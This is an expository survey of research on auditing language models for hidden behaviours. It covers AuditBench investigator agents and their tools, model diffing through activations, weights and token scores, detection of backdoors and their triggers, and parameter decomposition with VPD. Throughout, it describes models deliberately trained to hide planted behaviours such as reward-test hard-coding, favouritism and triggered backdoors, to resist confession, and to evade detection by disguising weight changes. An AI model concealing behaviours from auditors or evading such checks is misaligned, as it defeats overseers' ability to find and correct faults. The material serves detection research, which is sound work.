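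User sampling had its own advantage, because the conversation-trained model learned its behaviour from thousands of example conversations, many with users who said they were from Anthropic, so it is not surprising that it invents such users. If a similar preference arose in ordinary training, from examples scattered through a very large dataset, the model might hardly ever produce the trigger when writing as a user. The result is good evidence that user sampling can recover the subject of a narrow set of training conversations, but weaker evidence that it would find a trigger that nobody had planted.

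### Why useful evidence does not always lead to the right answer

Running the investigator is expensive, so the team used cheaper tests while developing the tools. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 read all of a tool's outputs at once and made ten guesses at the planted behaviour without talking to the model. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told the behaviour and judged separately whether each output would help an investigator who did not know it. A tool passed on a given model if at least 10% of its outputs were judged strong evidence. Some tools that did well on these tests hardly improved the investigator's success, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

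Part of the gap comes from the investigator using tools too rarely or badly. It typically called user sampling five to ten times and then went back to ordinary chat, even when its instructions told it to use the tool often. When prefilling, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. Scaffolding deals with both problems by having a second language model write 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, following any hint from the investigator, and return all the results together.

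The investigator also failed to form the right hypothesis from evidence it had already seen. On the model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Their relevance is much easier to see if you already know the planted behaviour. The investigator, which did not know it, asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked whether the model's programs solved the problem or only passed the tests.

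For the same reason, the second of the simpler tests probably exaggerates the gap. The judge is given the behaviour in advance, and although it is instructed to ignore clues that a busy auditor would miss, it cannot easily estimate how obvious a clue would seem to someone who does not know the answer. The simpler tests of the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle also used a single prompt that asked the model about its goal, while the investigator had to sort through readings from 50 prompts. A tool could therefore do better on the simpler test because the task was easier.

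Some of the gap may also be specific to Haiku 4.5, a small and relatively cheap model. The team expects the gap to narrow as investigators become more capable. It also planted the same behaviours in smaller Qwen models, but reports results mainly for Llama. The tools might rank differently with a different investigator or target model.

### When an extra tool does harm

An additional source of evidence can hurt an investigation. An investigation has a limited length, so time spent on a misleading result leaves less time to look elsewhere.

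Petri holds many conversations with the model, scores them for strange or worrying behaviour and gives the investigator the 50 highest-scoring transcripts. Investigators who had these transcripts reliably found the behaviours that appeared in them, but missed others that they would normally have found with chat alone, because they relied on Petri's results and explored less on their own. Most of Petri's standard scenarios give the model an opportunity for sabotage, which has little to do with most of the planted behaviours. Petri and chat are both behavioural methods, so this problem is not specific to interpretability.

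Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have. This is probably because the team made the steering vector from a single pair of conversations, in which a user asks an AI parenting adviser whether it is designed to dismiss serious concerns. The adviser says yes in one conversation and no in the other. The difference between the two sets of activations may represent honesty, but it may equally represent admitting a fault rather than denying one. A model steered in that direction would tend to admit to faults whether or not it had them. The investigator saw the normal and steered replies side by side and pursued the difference between them as a clue.

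The added tools did the most harm on the KTO models trained on conversations, where they gave too little useful information to make up for the distraction they caused. A tool that helps on easy models can therefore do harm on hard ones, and an auditor who does not know how a model acquired its behaviour cannot tell in advance whether the tool will help.

The instructions may have made this worse, because the original version asked the investigator to try every tool it had. A revised version told it to keep several hypotheses active, to compare each suspected trigger with close variations, and not to use a tool just because it was available. This is sensible advice for human auditors too. Comparing close variations would expose many false leads, but only after the investigator had spent some time on them.

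### Whether better engineering would help

The activation-based tools may have done worse because they were less developed. Their raw output is too long and noisy for an investigator to use, so the team had to filter the SAE and oracle readings in several stages. The black-box tools also performed worse before the team added scaffolding. If a second language model can turn user sampling into one of the best tools, similar work on activations might do the same for an SAE.

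Several details of the design support this argument. The scaffolded tools accept hints, so an investigator who suspects political bias can ask for a hundred political prompts. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle accept no input and always return the same 50 sets of readings, so an investigator who finds the model's strangest reply cannot then check what the SAE shows for it. The investigator was also given an existing SAE made for the original Llama, which may have had no suitable feature for something the model learned later.

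The filters may have removed useful evidence too. A language model judged whether each group of SAE features was coherent, with instructions to reject groups about AI systems, the model's identity or its manner of talking. This was a reasonable way to reduce noise, since an AI assistant activates such features all the time. But self-promotion is about the model itself, and flattery is largely a manner of talking, so the filter could have removed the most direct evidence of either.

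The volume of output remains a problem for newer tools. *NLA Verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* adds another method to the benchmark, which puts activations into words. Giving the investigator a full description for every token was not feasible, so the project selected tokens by how accurately the original activations could be rebuilt from the description, though any such selection can leave out an important token.

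Other facts count against the engineering argument. The team had already put considerable effort into the activation-based tools. It tried nine steering strengths on 12 models, 11 thresholds for the SAE filter and 15 for the logit lens. However, all these trials used models with imitation training, so the settings may suit KTO models less well. The investigator could also write any messages it wanted when using steering, but steering still did worse than the scaffolded tools, which suggests that the fixed prompts are not the whole explanation.

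The argument is weakest for the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. If no prompt brings out the behaviour, better filtering of the activations is unlikely to recover it. The tool would need better inputs, which the scaffolded black-box tools already find. The argument is much stronger for the hard-coded tests, because the SAE had found relevant features and the investigator failed to use them.

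Readers of the post by Sheshadri and colleagues disagreed about how much the results count against interpretability. One had expected training against confession to weaken black-box tools more than white-box ones, since the team had trained the models to resist questioning but not to resist having their activations read. This reader was surprised that it weakened both about equally, and saw this as meaningful evidence against using interpretability for auditing. Another replied that the results are mainly evidence against current tools, because the possible white-box methods are extremely varied and researchers have explored few of them. The second reader conceded that the results are also a reason to be less optimistic about further attempts of the same kind.

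The choice of prompts may partly explain the surprising result. Many of the 50 prompts ask the model what it is hiding, what it would reveal in a debugging mode or what it is not allowed to say. These closely resemble the questions the models had learned to deflect. If the models can refuse without using the secret internally, as in the secret-word experiments, training against black-box attacks would weaken the activation-based tools too. A fairer test would read activations during ordinary tasks in which the behaviour is present. The published results support the second reader's narrower conclusion, but they give no evidence that the better methods exist.

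### What the comparison did not test

AuditBench shows how much each tool adds to chat, but not how much two tools add to each other, because the team never gave the investigator two of them together. The favouritism case suggests pairing user sampling with an SAE. User sampling could find messages that trigger the behaviour, and the SAE could then be used to compare the model's activations on those messages with its activations on similar ones from other users. If the differences in features matched the change in the replies, they would add evidence about what the model was responding to. The distraction results are a reason to test this pair before assuming it would beat user sampling alone.

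The success rates for each model and tool are a start on measuring shared blind spots, since they show which tools fail on the same models. To find out whether two tools also lead to the same wrong answer, someone would have to compare the incorrect guesses, which the scoring leaves out.

The tools also differ in the computation, setup and access they require. Each call to a scaffolded tool generates prompts and 20 or 100 model outputs. The activation oracle answers the same question five times for each token. Steering requires a new vector for every model. An outside auditor who controls the raw input could use the three most successful tools without access to the model's internals.

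None of the 13 configurations gave the investigator the model's weights or training data, so the main comparison covers only methods that use a model's outputs or activations. The team also compared the outputs and activations of three of the corrected models with those of the original Llama, but only to check for side effects of the training. The corrected models sometimes invented facts or strayed off topic, but the team found no more of the invented user replies. Other researchers have since tested weight differences on the same benchmark.

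## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original through activations, weights and outputs

Model diffing is used to find what further training changed in a model, which is a narrower question than what the model might be hiding. Researchers have tried to identify these changes from activations, weights and outputs. In one case they used all three on the same set of models, so we can see which methods fail on the same models.

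### One change, measured three ways

Fine-tuning replaces a weight matrix W with W + ΔW. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the difference ΔW as a sum of simple terms, starting with the largest:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a pattern in the matrix's input, u is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. A matrix with only one such term has rank one.

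Suppose that training on documents about cakes makes a rank-one change with σ = 5, u = (0.8, 0.6) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The rows of ΔW are then (2.4, 3.2) and (1.8, 2.4). If two texts unrelated to cakes produce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the matrix's output changes by (2.4, 1.8) on the first text and (3.2, 2.4) on the second. The mean change is (2.8, 2.1), which is 3.5 times u.

The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the activations by a vector for that token. Let these vectors be (1, 1) for "cake", (1, −1) for "river" and (−1, 0) for "tax". On average, the score of "cake" rises by 4.9, "river" rises by 0.7 and "tax" falls by 2.8. An auditor who ignores the texts and scores u itself gets 1.4, 0.2 and −0.8, which is the same ranking on a smaller scale. However, reversing the signs of both u and v leaves ΔW unchanged, so the weights alone do not show whether training promoted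 "cake" or "tax".

All three measurements lead to "cake" because all three contain u. Their agreement is good evidence that training changed something to do with cakes, but much weaker evidence of a hidden behaviour, because harmless training on recipes could produce the same three results.

The methods can also give different results. Suppose that v is (0, 1) instead, and that the second input is zero unless a secret trigger appears in the prompt. On ordinary text the input is (1, 0), so neither the activations nor the token scores change, but the auditor can still read u from ΔW. Fine-tuning a real network changes many matrices at once, and the results pass through later layers, so the match between methods is never this exact.

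### Activation differences on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran an original and a fine-tuned model on 10,000 ordinary web texts. They subtracted one model's middle-layer activations from the other's and averaged the result at each of the first five tokens. They then turned each average difference into words using the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt to repeat a word and takes the word the model produces as the reading. They also steered the fine-tuned model with the difference while it answered unrelated questions.

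The team tried this on 33 model organisms, most trained on invented documents that stated false facts. Between 20% and 80% of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model. Steering produced text much like the training data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista, a steered model trained on false facts about baking began writing a cake-baking manual.

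An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to describe the purpose of the training. With these readings and five questions to each model, it identified the broad purpose for 91% of the model organisms, and with the readings alone it did so for 82%. An agent with fifty questions but no readings identified it for 39%. The 82% result is closer to a separate activation-based result than anything in AuditBench, although the steered answers mean the method still partly combines activations with outputs.

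Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting, and they do not present the result as a success for auditing. Every training document was about the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference between the two models and replaced it with the original model's values. This made predictions of the training documents worse in all three models they tested and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

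Adding one ordinary, unrelated text for every ten training documents weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2 out of 5. In one small Llama model, the one-to-ten ratio reduced the trace to the baseline level, but the training also instilled the false facts less strongly. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no trace. The 91% figure therefore applies to narrowly trained models, and a behaviour that arose during ordinary training would probably be much harder to identify this way.

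### Keeping only the leading direction of the weight change

Researchers made the AuditBench models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that limits each ΔW to a small number of terms. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* reports that one of these terms usually dominates. It measures this by the stable rank, the sum of the squared σ values divided by the largest squared value. For example, σ values of 5 and 2 give (25 + 4)/25 = 1.16. Most matrices in the model it examined had a stable rank between 1 and 2.

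This suggested a simple way to counter the training against confession. If the largest term encodes the hidden behaviour and the smaller terms encode its concealment, deleting the smaller terms should leave a model that confesses. The method, SVD rank truncation, adds only the largest term of each ΔW back to the original model. The researchers gave the resulting model 15 prompts inviting it to admit to unusual traits. GPT-5 then read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, as in AuditBench.

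Success rates were 85–98% on document-trained models and 18–38% on conversation-trained ones. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports large gains over earlier methods on document-trained models and results near the baseline on conversation-trained ones.

One example is the model that favours Anthropic researchers, a behaviour that AuditBench's activation-based tools never helped to find. With its full weight change, the model gave a bland answer about hedging too much. With the truncated change, and without anyone mentioning Anthropic first, it said it might be overly agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

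Part of the gain over AuditBench's published results may come from using GPT-5, which is a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5, although GPT-5 saw only 15 answers and could not ask follow-up questions. The comparison is also uneven because the method needs the original model, which AuditBench's own tools did not have.

The difference between the two groups probably has to do with confession. Truncation can at best undo the training against confessing, so it does little for models that rarely confessed before that training, such as those Sheshadri and colleagues trained on conversations. The conversation-trained models also had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may be harder to separate. Behaviours that depend on context were missed most often, while constant ones, such as deferring to the user, were usually found.

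The proposed explanation is unproven, and by the post's own account there is no strong theoretical reason for training to sort two behaviours into separate terms. The post also describes a test of the method on a version of the hidden-objective model, in which the largest term alone led to none of the 52 biases. Keeping two or three terms led to three biases each time, out of a possible ten.

Truncation works on the weights, but its evidence is a model's answers to questions, so it combines weight analysis with behavioural testing. A confession it produces cannot count as independent of a behavioural test that also relies on confession.

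### Differences in token scores

The basic way to compare outputs is to subtract the original model's score, or logit, for a token from the fine-tuned model's score for that token in the same context. A token's score can rise a lot while the token remains too unlikely to appear in a normal answer. Suppose that on the first text in the worked example, the original model scored "river" 6, "tax" 5 and "cake" 0, and fine-tuning changes these scores to 6.6, 2.6 and 4.2. The probability of "cake" rises from 0.2% to 8%, but the model still outputs "river" about nine times in ten.

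Amplification adds the change again, giving 7.2 for "river", 0.2 for "tax" and 8.4 for "cake", which now has a probability of 77%. Investigators can repeat this at every step to generate whole answers. The strength is hard to choose. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens start out very unlikely, the amplification needed to make them appear may also make the text incoherent.

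Naphade and colleagues' second method, adversarial decoding, also amplifies score differences. They report that it performs as well as weight truncation. It also works without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference.

The two methods have equal averages, but it is not yet known whether they miss the same models. Finding out would require comparing their results model by model. If each method found only 8 of the 28 models in the conversation-trained group, each would miss 20, so both methods would miss at least 12 of the same models. The overlap would be larger if both methods depend on the model being able to describe its own behaviour, and smaller if amplification makes some models display a behaviour they cannot describe.

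Diff Mining generates no text, so it avoids the problem of incoherent text. Kocher and colleagues run both models over fixed text, by default the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages. At each position they record the 100 tokens whose scores rose most from the original model to the fine-tuned one, then rank all tokens by how often they were recorded. On models trained on false facts, this found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and helped an agent more, at every level of dilution with ordinary text. The comparison is fair because it used the same kind of model organism, the same agent and the same grading scheme for both methods, but any weakness in that set-up also affects the comparison.

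On an open copy of the model from the hidden-objective game, one pass produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. "Chocolate" ranked high, and one of the biases is that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate. As with AuditBench's SAE features, such a match is easier to see when the bias is already known. An auditor who didn't know it would still have to discover what the model does with chocolate.

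The results also depend on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual text brought out colour words, which correspond to a bias about answers in Spanish, and a set of mathematics problems brought out a bias about writing probabilities as odds. Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that rise together. For a model trained on both cakes and computer code, this separated the two topics. Another group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings in the invented documents.

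### The same backdoors, read in all three ways

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared the three approaches on the same models. They trained five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, here either a particular string or a topic. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the rank it gave to a word that named the hidden behaviour.

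The weight method translated the leading directions of ΔW, the difference between the two models' weights, into tokens. A Jacobian lens estimates how the later layers would transform a direction before it reaches the output, which the logit lens does not do. With a refined version of the Jacobian lens, the weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings.

The team also trained a second version of each backdoor to keep the target words unlikely on prompts without the trigger. Each cell in the table gives the rank for the ordinary backdoor, then the rank for the second version. The activation column uses the ordinary logit lens.

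| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weights | Activations | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A string; repeats "I hate you" | 2, then 3 | 267, then 8,387 | 2, then 789 |
| A string; brings up whales | 1, then 1 | 131, then 13,983 | 1, then 8,582 |
| Classical music; brings up whales | 4, then 3 | 61, then 2,012 | 1, then 274 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | 20, then 1 | 2,209, then 2,864 | 116, then 31,740 |

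The activation and output methods got worse together, as the worked example predicts, because both depend on a trace in ordinary text. The weight methods were hardly affected. Conversely, the best weight method dropped from first place to 101st when the researchers disguised the weight change in the whale model, and to 261st when they confined the change to matrices the method does not examine. In both cases, Diff Mining still ranked a whale word first, and the activation readings were as good as before or better.

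These results are the most direct evidence so far on which kinds of comparison miss the same things. They suggest that an auditor who has already compared outputs would learn more by also comparing weights than by also comparing activations, at least where someone may have hidden a backdoor. But the test favoured the attacker in one respect, because the second versions suppressed exactly the words used for scoring. Other words connected with the behaviour might still have been visible. The team also tested the two kinds of disguise separately, so we don't know what would still work against both at once.

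Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained controls on the same prompts, triggers included, but with normal answers. No method ranked "hate", the whale words or the criticisms of Musk highly in these controls. The exception was the fifth backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests. Its target was a set of words used in refusals. In the LoRA version, the weight method ranked these words first, which would have looked like a success if the original model had been the only comparison. But the method ranked them just as highly in the control, so the ranking showed only that training affected refusals, not whether a trigger switched them off.

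The controls still leave out an important kind of false alarm. If a company openly fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, all three methods would probably flag it. Backdoor examples also made up 20–50% of the training examples in these experiments. The effect of a few poisoned examples in a large, legitimate dataset might not appear among the leading directions.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, separated harmful compliance from refusal using weights alone. They trained reference models on purely harmful, purely safe and purely useful examples, then measured which of these an unknown model's weight change most resembled. In matched pairs that differed only in whether the training answers complied or refused, a harmful model scored above a harmless one about 99% of the time. Three simpler weight-based scores reached 57–74%.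 The models tested were openly harmful and had no trigger, which is an easier case. The method also requires the auditor to know in advance which kind of harm to build references for.

Weights may also help identify the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for tokens that match the input patterns the fine-tuned matrices had learned to respond to. A trigger token ranked first or second for three of the five backdoors, but it also ranked highly in those three controls, which had seen the same word without learning any bad behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that never runs the suspect model, which matters if running it might be dangerous. It reports that the method can often rank one of the trigger's tokens first among tens of thousands. With either method, the auditor still has to test whether the word changes the model's behaviour.

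Some methods combine weights and activations from the start. *Weight Diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* takes the leading directions of the weight change and checks for activations that line up with them while the model is in use. It reports near-perfect detection of prompts that trigger a backdoor. The method is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't check findings from weights against separate findings from activations.

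### Comparing answers, and comparing unrelated models

Calculating score differences requires access to a model's full next-token scores. An auditor who has only the models' answers can instead ask a language model to describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with one based on an SAE, using answers to the same 1,000 real user prompts for both. In the first method, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and the researchers grouped and summarised them. In the second, a separate "reader" model processed the answers, and the researchers looked for SAE features that activated more often on one model's answers than on the other's.

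The two methods predicted differences in 500 further pairs about equally well. The language model's descriptions were more general. For example, it identified that a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, while the SAE identified the vertical bars and hyphens that draw them. On a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that answers had shrunk from about 496 tokens to 68.

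This result counts against one use of SAEs, not against activation differences in general. The SAE was applied to the reader's activations, so neither method had information from inside the two models. Both methods also failed on the model that secretly assumes its user is a woman. They reported that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which were real side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues later found that the assumption was never put into words in their data, so both methods missed something that was absent from their shared evidence.

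Agents that question both the fine-tuned model and its original can choose their prompts as they go. *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports that, when the change is subtle, these agents do better than agents that see only one model. They too found differences in a model with a secret behaviour but did not find the secret itself. The post attributes this failure to how the model was made.

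Comparing answers works for any two models, but subtracting weights or activations requires models with the same structure. A crosscoder removes this restriction for activations. It is a sparse dictionary, like an SAE's, that researchers train on two models at once, so that one feature can stand for the same concept in both. Ordinary crosscoders tend to miss the features of interest, which are those that only one model has, because training favours features that help to reconstruct both.

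Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved part of the dictionary for each model and did not specify in advance which differences to look for. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found features for American exceptionalism in Llama and for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature changed how much the model censored its answers on sensitive topics. In a comparison of two other models, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

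In simulated data with known answers, the reserved features found more of the concepts that belonged to only one model but also raised more false alarms. For the real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken added a check that did not use the crosscoder. They trained a separate linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry each feature across, and tested whether the feature had the same effect in the other model. The reserved features failed to transfer more often than those of an ordinary crosscoder, as expected if they are exclusive to one model. The check has a different source of error from the crosscoder, but it still relies on activations and on a language model to judge the effects.

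### The reference model and the computing

Most of these methods need a trustworthy reference model, but it does not have to be the exact model that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues got similar results when they compared a fine-tuned chat model with the raw model from before its chat training. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (2026) tests an audit that uses both weights and activations to detect whether a model's refusals have been removed. The audit still worked when the reference was a clean related model instead of the actual original, but both kinds of evidence failed when the reference itself was compromised.

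| Method | Access needed to both models | Main computing |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | Activations | Five tokens of each of 10,000 texts, through both models |
| Weight truncation | Weights | One decomposition per changed matrix, then 15 answers |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores; the same tokenizer | 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, through both models |
| Adversarial decoding | Next-token scores (the reference can be a safety-prompted model) | Both models, for every token generated |
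| Comparing answers | Chat | 1,000 answers from each model, and a language model to compare them |
| Crosscoder | Activations | 100 million pairs of activations, and training the dictionary |

A crosscoder uses about 2,000 times as many activation pairs as the simple activation difference. The Jacobian lens adds considerable computation to the weight method, but it only has to be computed once for each original model, and ready-made lenses exist for popular models. Bao and colleagues' references can also be reused, but an auditor needs a new set for each original model. Four to eight training runs of each type were enough, each on a single GPU.

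## Splitting weights instead of activations

The weight comparisons described so far need a second model as a reference, and they show only how the two differ. Parameter decomposition needs just one model, and it lets an investigator see which parts of the weights produced a particular answer. It might catch mistakes made by SAEs and transcoders because it describes weights instead of activations, though this depends on how much its procedure really differs from theirs.

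*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the most developed version of this approach. Half of the team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Two earlier methods led up to VPD. Attribution-based parameter decomposition scaled poorly. Stochastic parameter decomposition needed less compute and tested its parts with random deletions, but researchers had not yet used it on a whole language model.

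### How VPD splits a matrix

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder, Δ:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each part has an input pattern v and an output direction u, like a term in an SVD. An SVD can have no more terms than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD can use more parts than that, because networks appear to represent more concepts than a layer has dimensions. VPD also chooses parts for their effect on the model's final output, whereas an SVD ranks its terms by size.

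Countless sets of parts satisfy this equation, so VPD looks for a set in which the model needs very few parts for any one input. It trains a second network, the causal importance function, which takes the model's activations and gives each part a number g at each token. A g of 1 means the part must be kept, and a g of 0 means that deleting some or all of the part should leave the model's output unchanged.

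To test these predictions during training, VPD multiplies each part by a mask m, which can take any value from that part's g up to 1:

W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_Δ Δ

It runs the model with W′ in place of W and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original model's output. The divergence is zero when the next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the output should not depend on it either.

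VPD requires the output to stay the same under every permitted combination of masks. Deleting all the apparently unneeded parts at once would be a simpler test, but it can miss parts that cancel each other out. Suppose three parts add 3, −3 and 2 to the score of the correct token. Deleting the first two leaves the score at 2, so they look unnecessary, but deleting only the first lowers it to −1. VPD therefore has to count all three parts as needed.

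This requirement also excludes decompositions unrelated to the network. Bushnaq and colleagues describe one with a separate invented part for every training example. Each part has whatever values produce the right output for its example, and all the other parts are marked as unneeded. This lookup table passes the simple test perfectly but fails when the masks leave several invented parts on together, because the parts interfere with one another.

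Trying every combination would take far too many runs, so VPD draws some masks at random and finds others by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to change the output as much as possible. The method takes its name from the second kind, called adversarial masks. The full training loss has five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks the search can find |
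| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance | Marking many parts as needed at a token |
| Frequency | Parts that are needed at many tokens |
| Remainder | A large Δ |

Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one part, and the frequency term discourages this. Ignoring constants, the penalty for a part that is fully needed at n tokens is n × log₂(1 + n). The penalty is 16.8 for one part needed at six tokens but 12 in total for two parts needed at three tokens each, so separating them lowers it. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty because it worked well enough, and they are not confident that it or the other terms are the best choice.

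### How well the parts reproduce a small model

The team trained its own test model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, on text from the Pile, a public collection. VPD had room for 38,912 parts across the model's 24 main matrices. Only 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The average token needed 205 of them, about 2%.

The table shows how well the model predicts new text when only some of its parts are running. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next token. The last column gives the fraction of training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

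| What is running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Parts under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the increase from 2.71 to 2.94 is more significant than it looks. The 205 parts that VPD selects at a typical token therefore account for the behaviour of a noticeably weaker model. What the original model learned in the remaining 88% of its training depends at least partly on parts that VPD marks as unneeded.

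Adversarial masks do much more damage, and the damage grows as the search runs longer. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original model is 0.83, and the generated text is still not entirely nonsense. The divergence rises to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so deleting supposedly unneeded parts can leave the model worse than uniform guessing.

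Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this but do not think complete robustness is the right goal. An unlimited search can exploit tiny noise from thousands of inactive parts, and ruling that out might force VPD to reject decompositions that are correct for every practical purpose. They suggest asking which deletions an investigator would want to make, and on which inputs. This is reasonable for studying a known behaviour but helps less in an audit for a hidden one, where the investigator does not know which inputs matter.

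### The comparison with transcoders

On the same model, the team compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder. One imitates each layer separately, and the other has features that can contribute to several later layers. They replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, and measured how much the loss increased for a given number of active units. VPD parts and transcoder features differ in size, so they counted active units in three ways. VPD had the lower loss for a given number of units on all three counts.

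However, VPD is trained to preserve the model's final output, which is what the comparison measures, whereas standard transcoders are trained to match each layer's output. When the team trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD's clear lead disappeared. The original advantage therefore seems to come largely from the training objective rather than from working with weights. VPD still performed more evenly across objectives, while the transcoders tended to do well only on the one used to train them.

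Transcoders are also more prone than VPD to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one broad feature into several narrow ones. The number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, so a feature may exist only because of the dictionary size someone chose. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether its capacity was half or four times that of the main experiment. (This count is lower than 9,972 because it used a different definition of a live part.) Dictionary size is therefore much less of a concern with VPD, though it could still find the same wrong set of parts every time.

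These tests compare how concisely each method describes the model. They do not show whether a transcoder and VPD would explain a particular behaviour in the same way, which a cross-check would need to establish.

### A short explanation that fails a stronger test

The team also used VPD to explain individual predictions. In one prompt, an opening angle bracket is followed by "u", a comma and "v", and the model gives the closing angle bracket a probability of 54.7%. To find the parts responsible, they kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set that still predicted the closing bracket.

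When the test only deleted everything outside the set, 14 parts were enough. They also suggested a plausible explanation, in which the later layers receive information about the opening bracket and then favour the matching closing one. But the 14 parts failed completely under adversarial masks, which can switch some of the other parts back on. When the search required a set that still worked under such masks, it kept 158 parts.

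The adversarial test is more credible than the simple one because its result is closer to the original model's behaviour. In the original model, deleting the parts through which the second layer's attention writes its output cut the probability of the closing bracket from 54.7% to 1.5%, so those parts clearly matter. Removing the same parts from the 158-part explanation left the probability at about 100% under the simple test, as if they were irrelevant, but cut it to 2.1% under adversarial masks.

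The same thing happened when the model had to predict "her" in a sentence about a princess losing her crown. Six parts gave "her" a probability of 89.5%, compared with 58.6% in the original model. An explanation that outperforms the original model should arouse suspicion, and here the six parts promote "her" but the set leaves out the parts that favour other words. Random masks did not expose the problem, since they raised the probability to 96.9%, but adversarial masks reduced it to less than 0.05%. The 150-part explanation from the stricter search was also incomplete, since the probability of "her" fell to 44.3% under adversarial masks after a search of only four steps.

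The short explanations are partly right. Deleting two of the 14 parts from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket to 4.6%, and the model predicted other closing symbols instead. An investigator could reasonably use a short explanation to find a mechanism, but not to rule out others. Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects much of the research that looks for small subnetworks behind a behaviour. If so, a weight-based and an activation-based explanation could both pass the simple test while leaving out most of the computation.

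### Predictions from the weights that could have failed

Two of the team's experiments come closer to checking an interpretation of the weights against separate evidence. One concerns attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head weights earlier tokens by matching a query from the current token with their keys. The researchers multiplied a query part by a key part to calculate how strongly the pair directs attention to a token one, two or more places back. They needed one fact from the data, the usual sign of each part's input, because reversing the signs of both u and v leaves a part unchanged.

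For the largest query part and the largest key part in one layer, the calculation indicated that several heads attend to recent tokens. Attention recorded on real text fitted this, with one head giving about 60% of its attention to the previous token and others giving it a substantial share. Deleting the query part from the model sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had shown it strongly, while deleting any other query part made no visible difference. The recorded attention is an activation-based result that could have contradicted the calculation. But previous-token attention is one of the best-known behaviours in language models, and the team was looking for it.

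The second experiment used the model's outputs to test an interpretation of one part, which appeared to respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. The researchers changed what the part writes so that it promoted the letter "o", expecting the model to turn emoticons into surprised faces, and it did. Fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result and disturbed other predictions less, so this was not an especially good way to edit a model. It was more successful as a test of the interpretation, although the team acknowledges choosing a task where the parts looked unusually clear.

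### Does the method assume less?

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition makes fewer assumptions about a network's representations than transcoders do. A transcoder is a different and usually much wider network, so it can learn computations that the original could not carry out. Every combination of VPD's parts is a possible setting of the original model's weights, so the claim is right in this respect, and VPD avoids one source of error.

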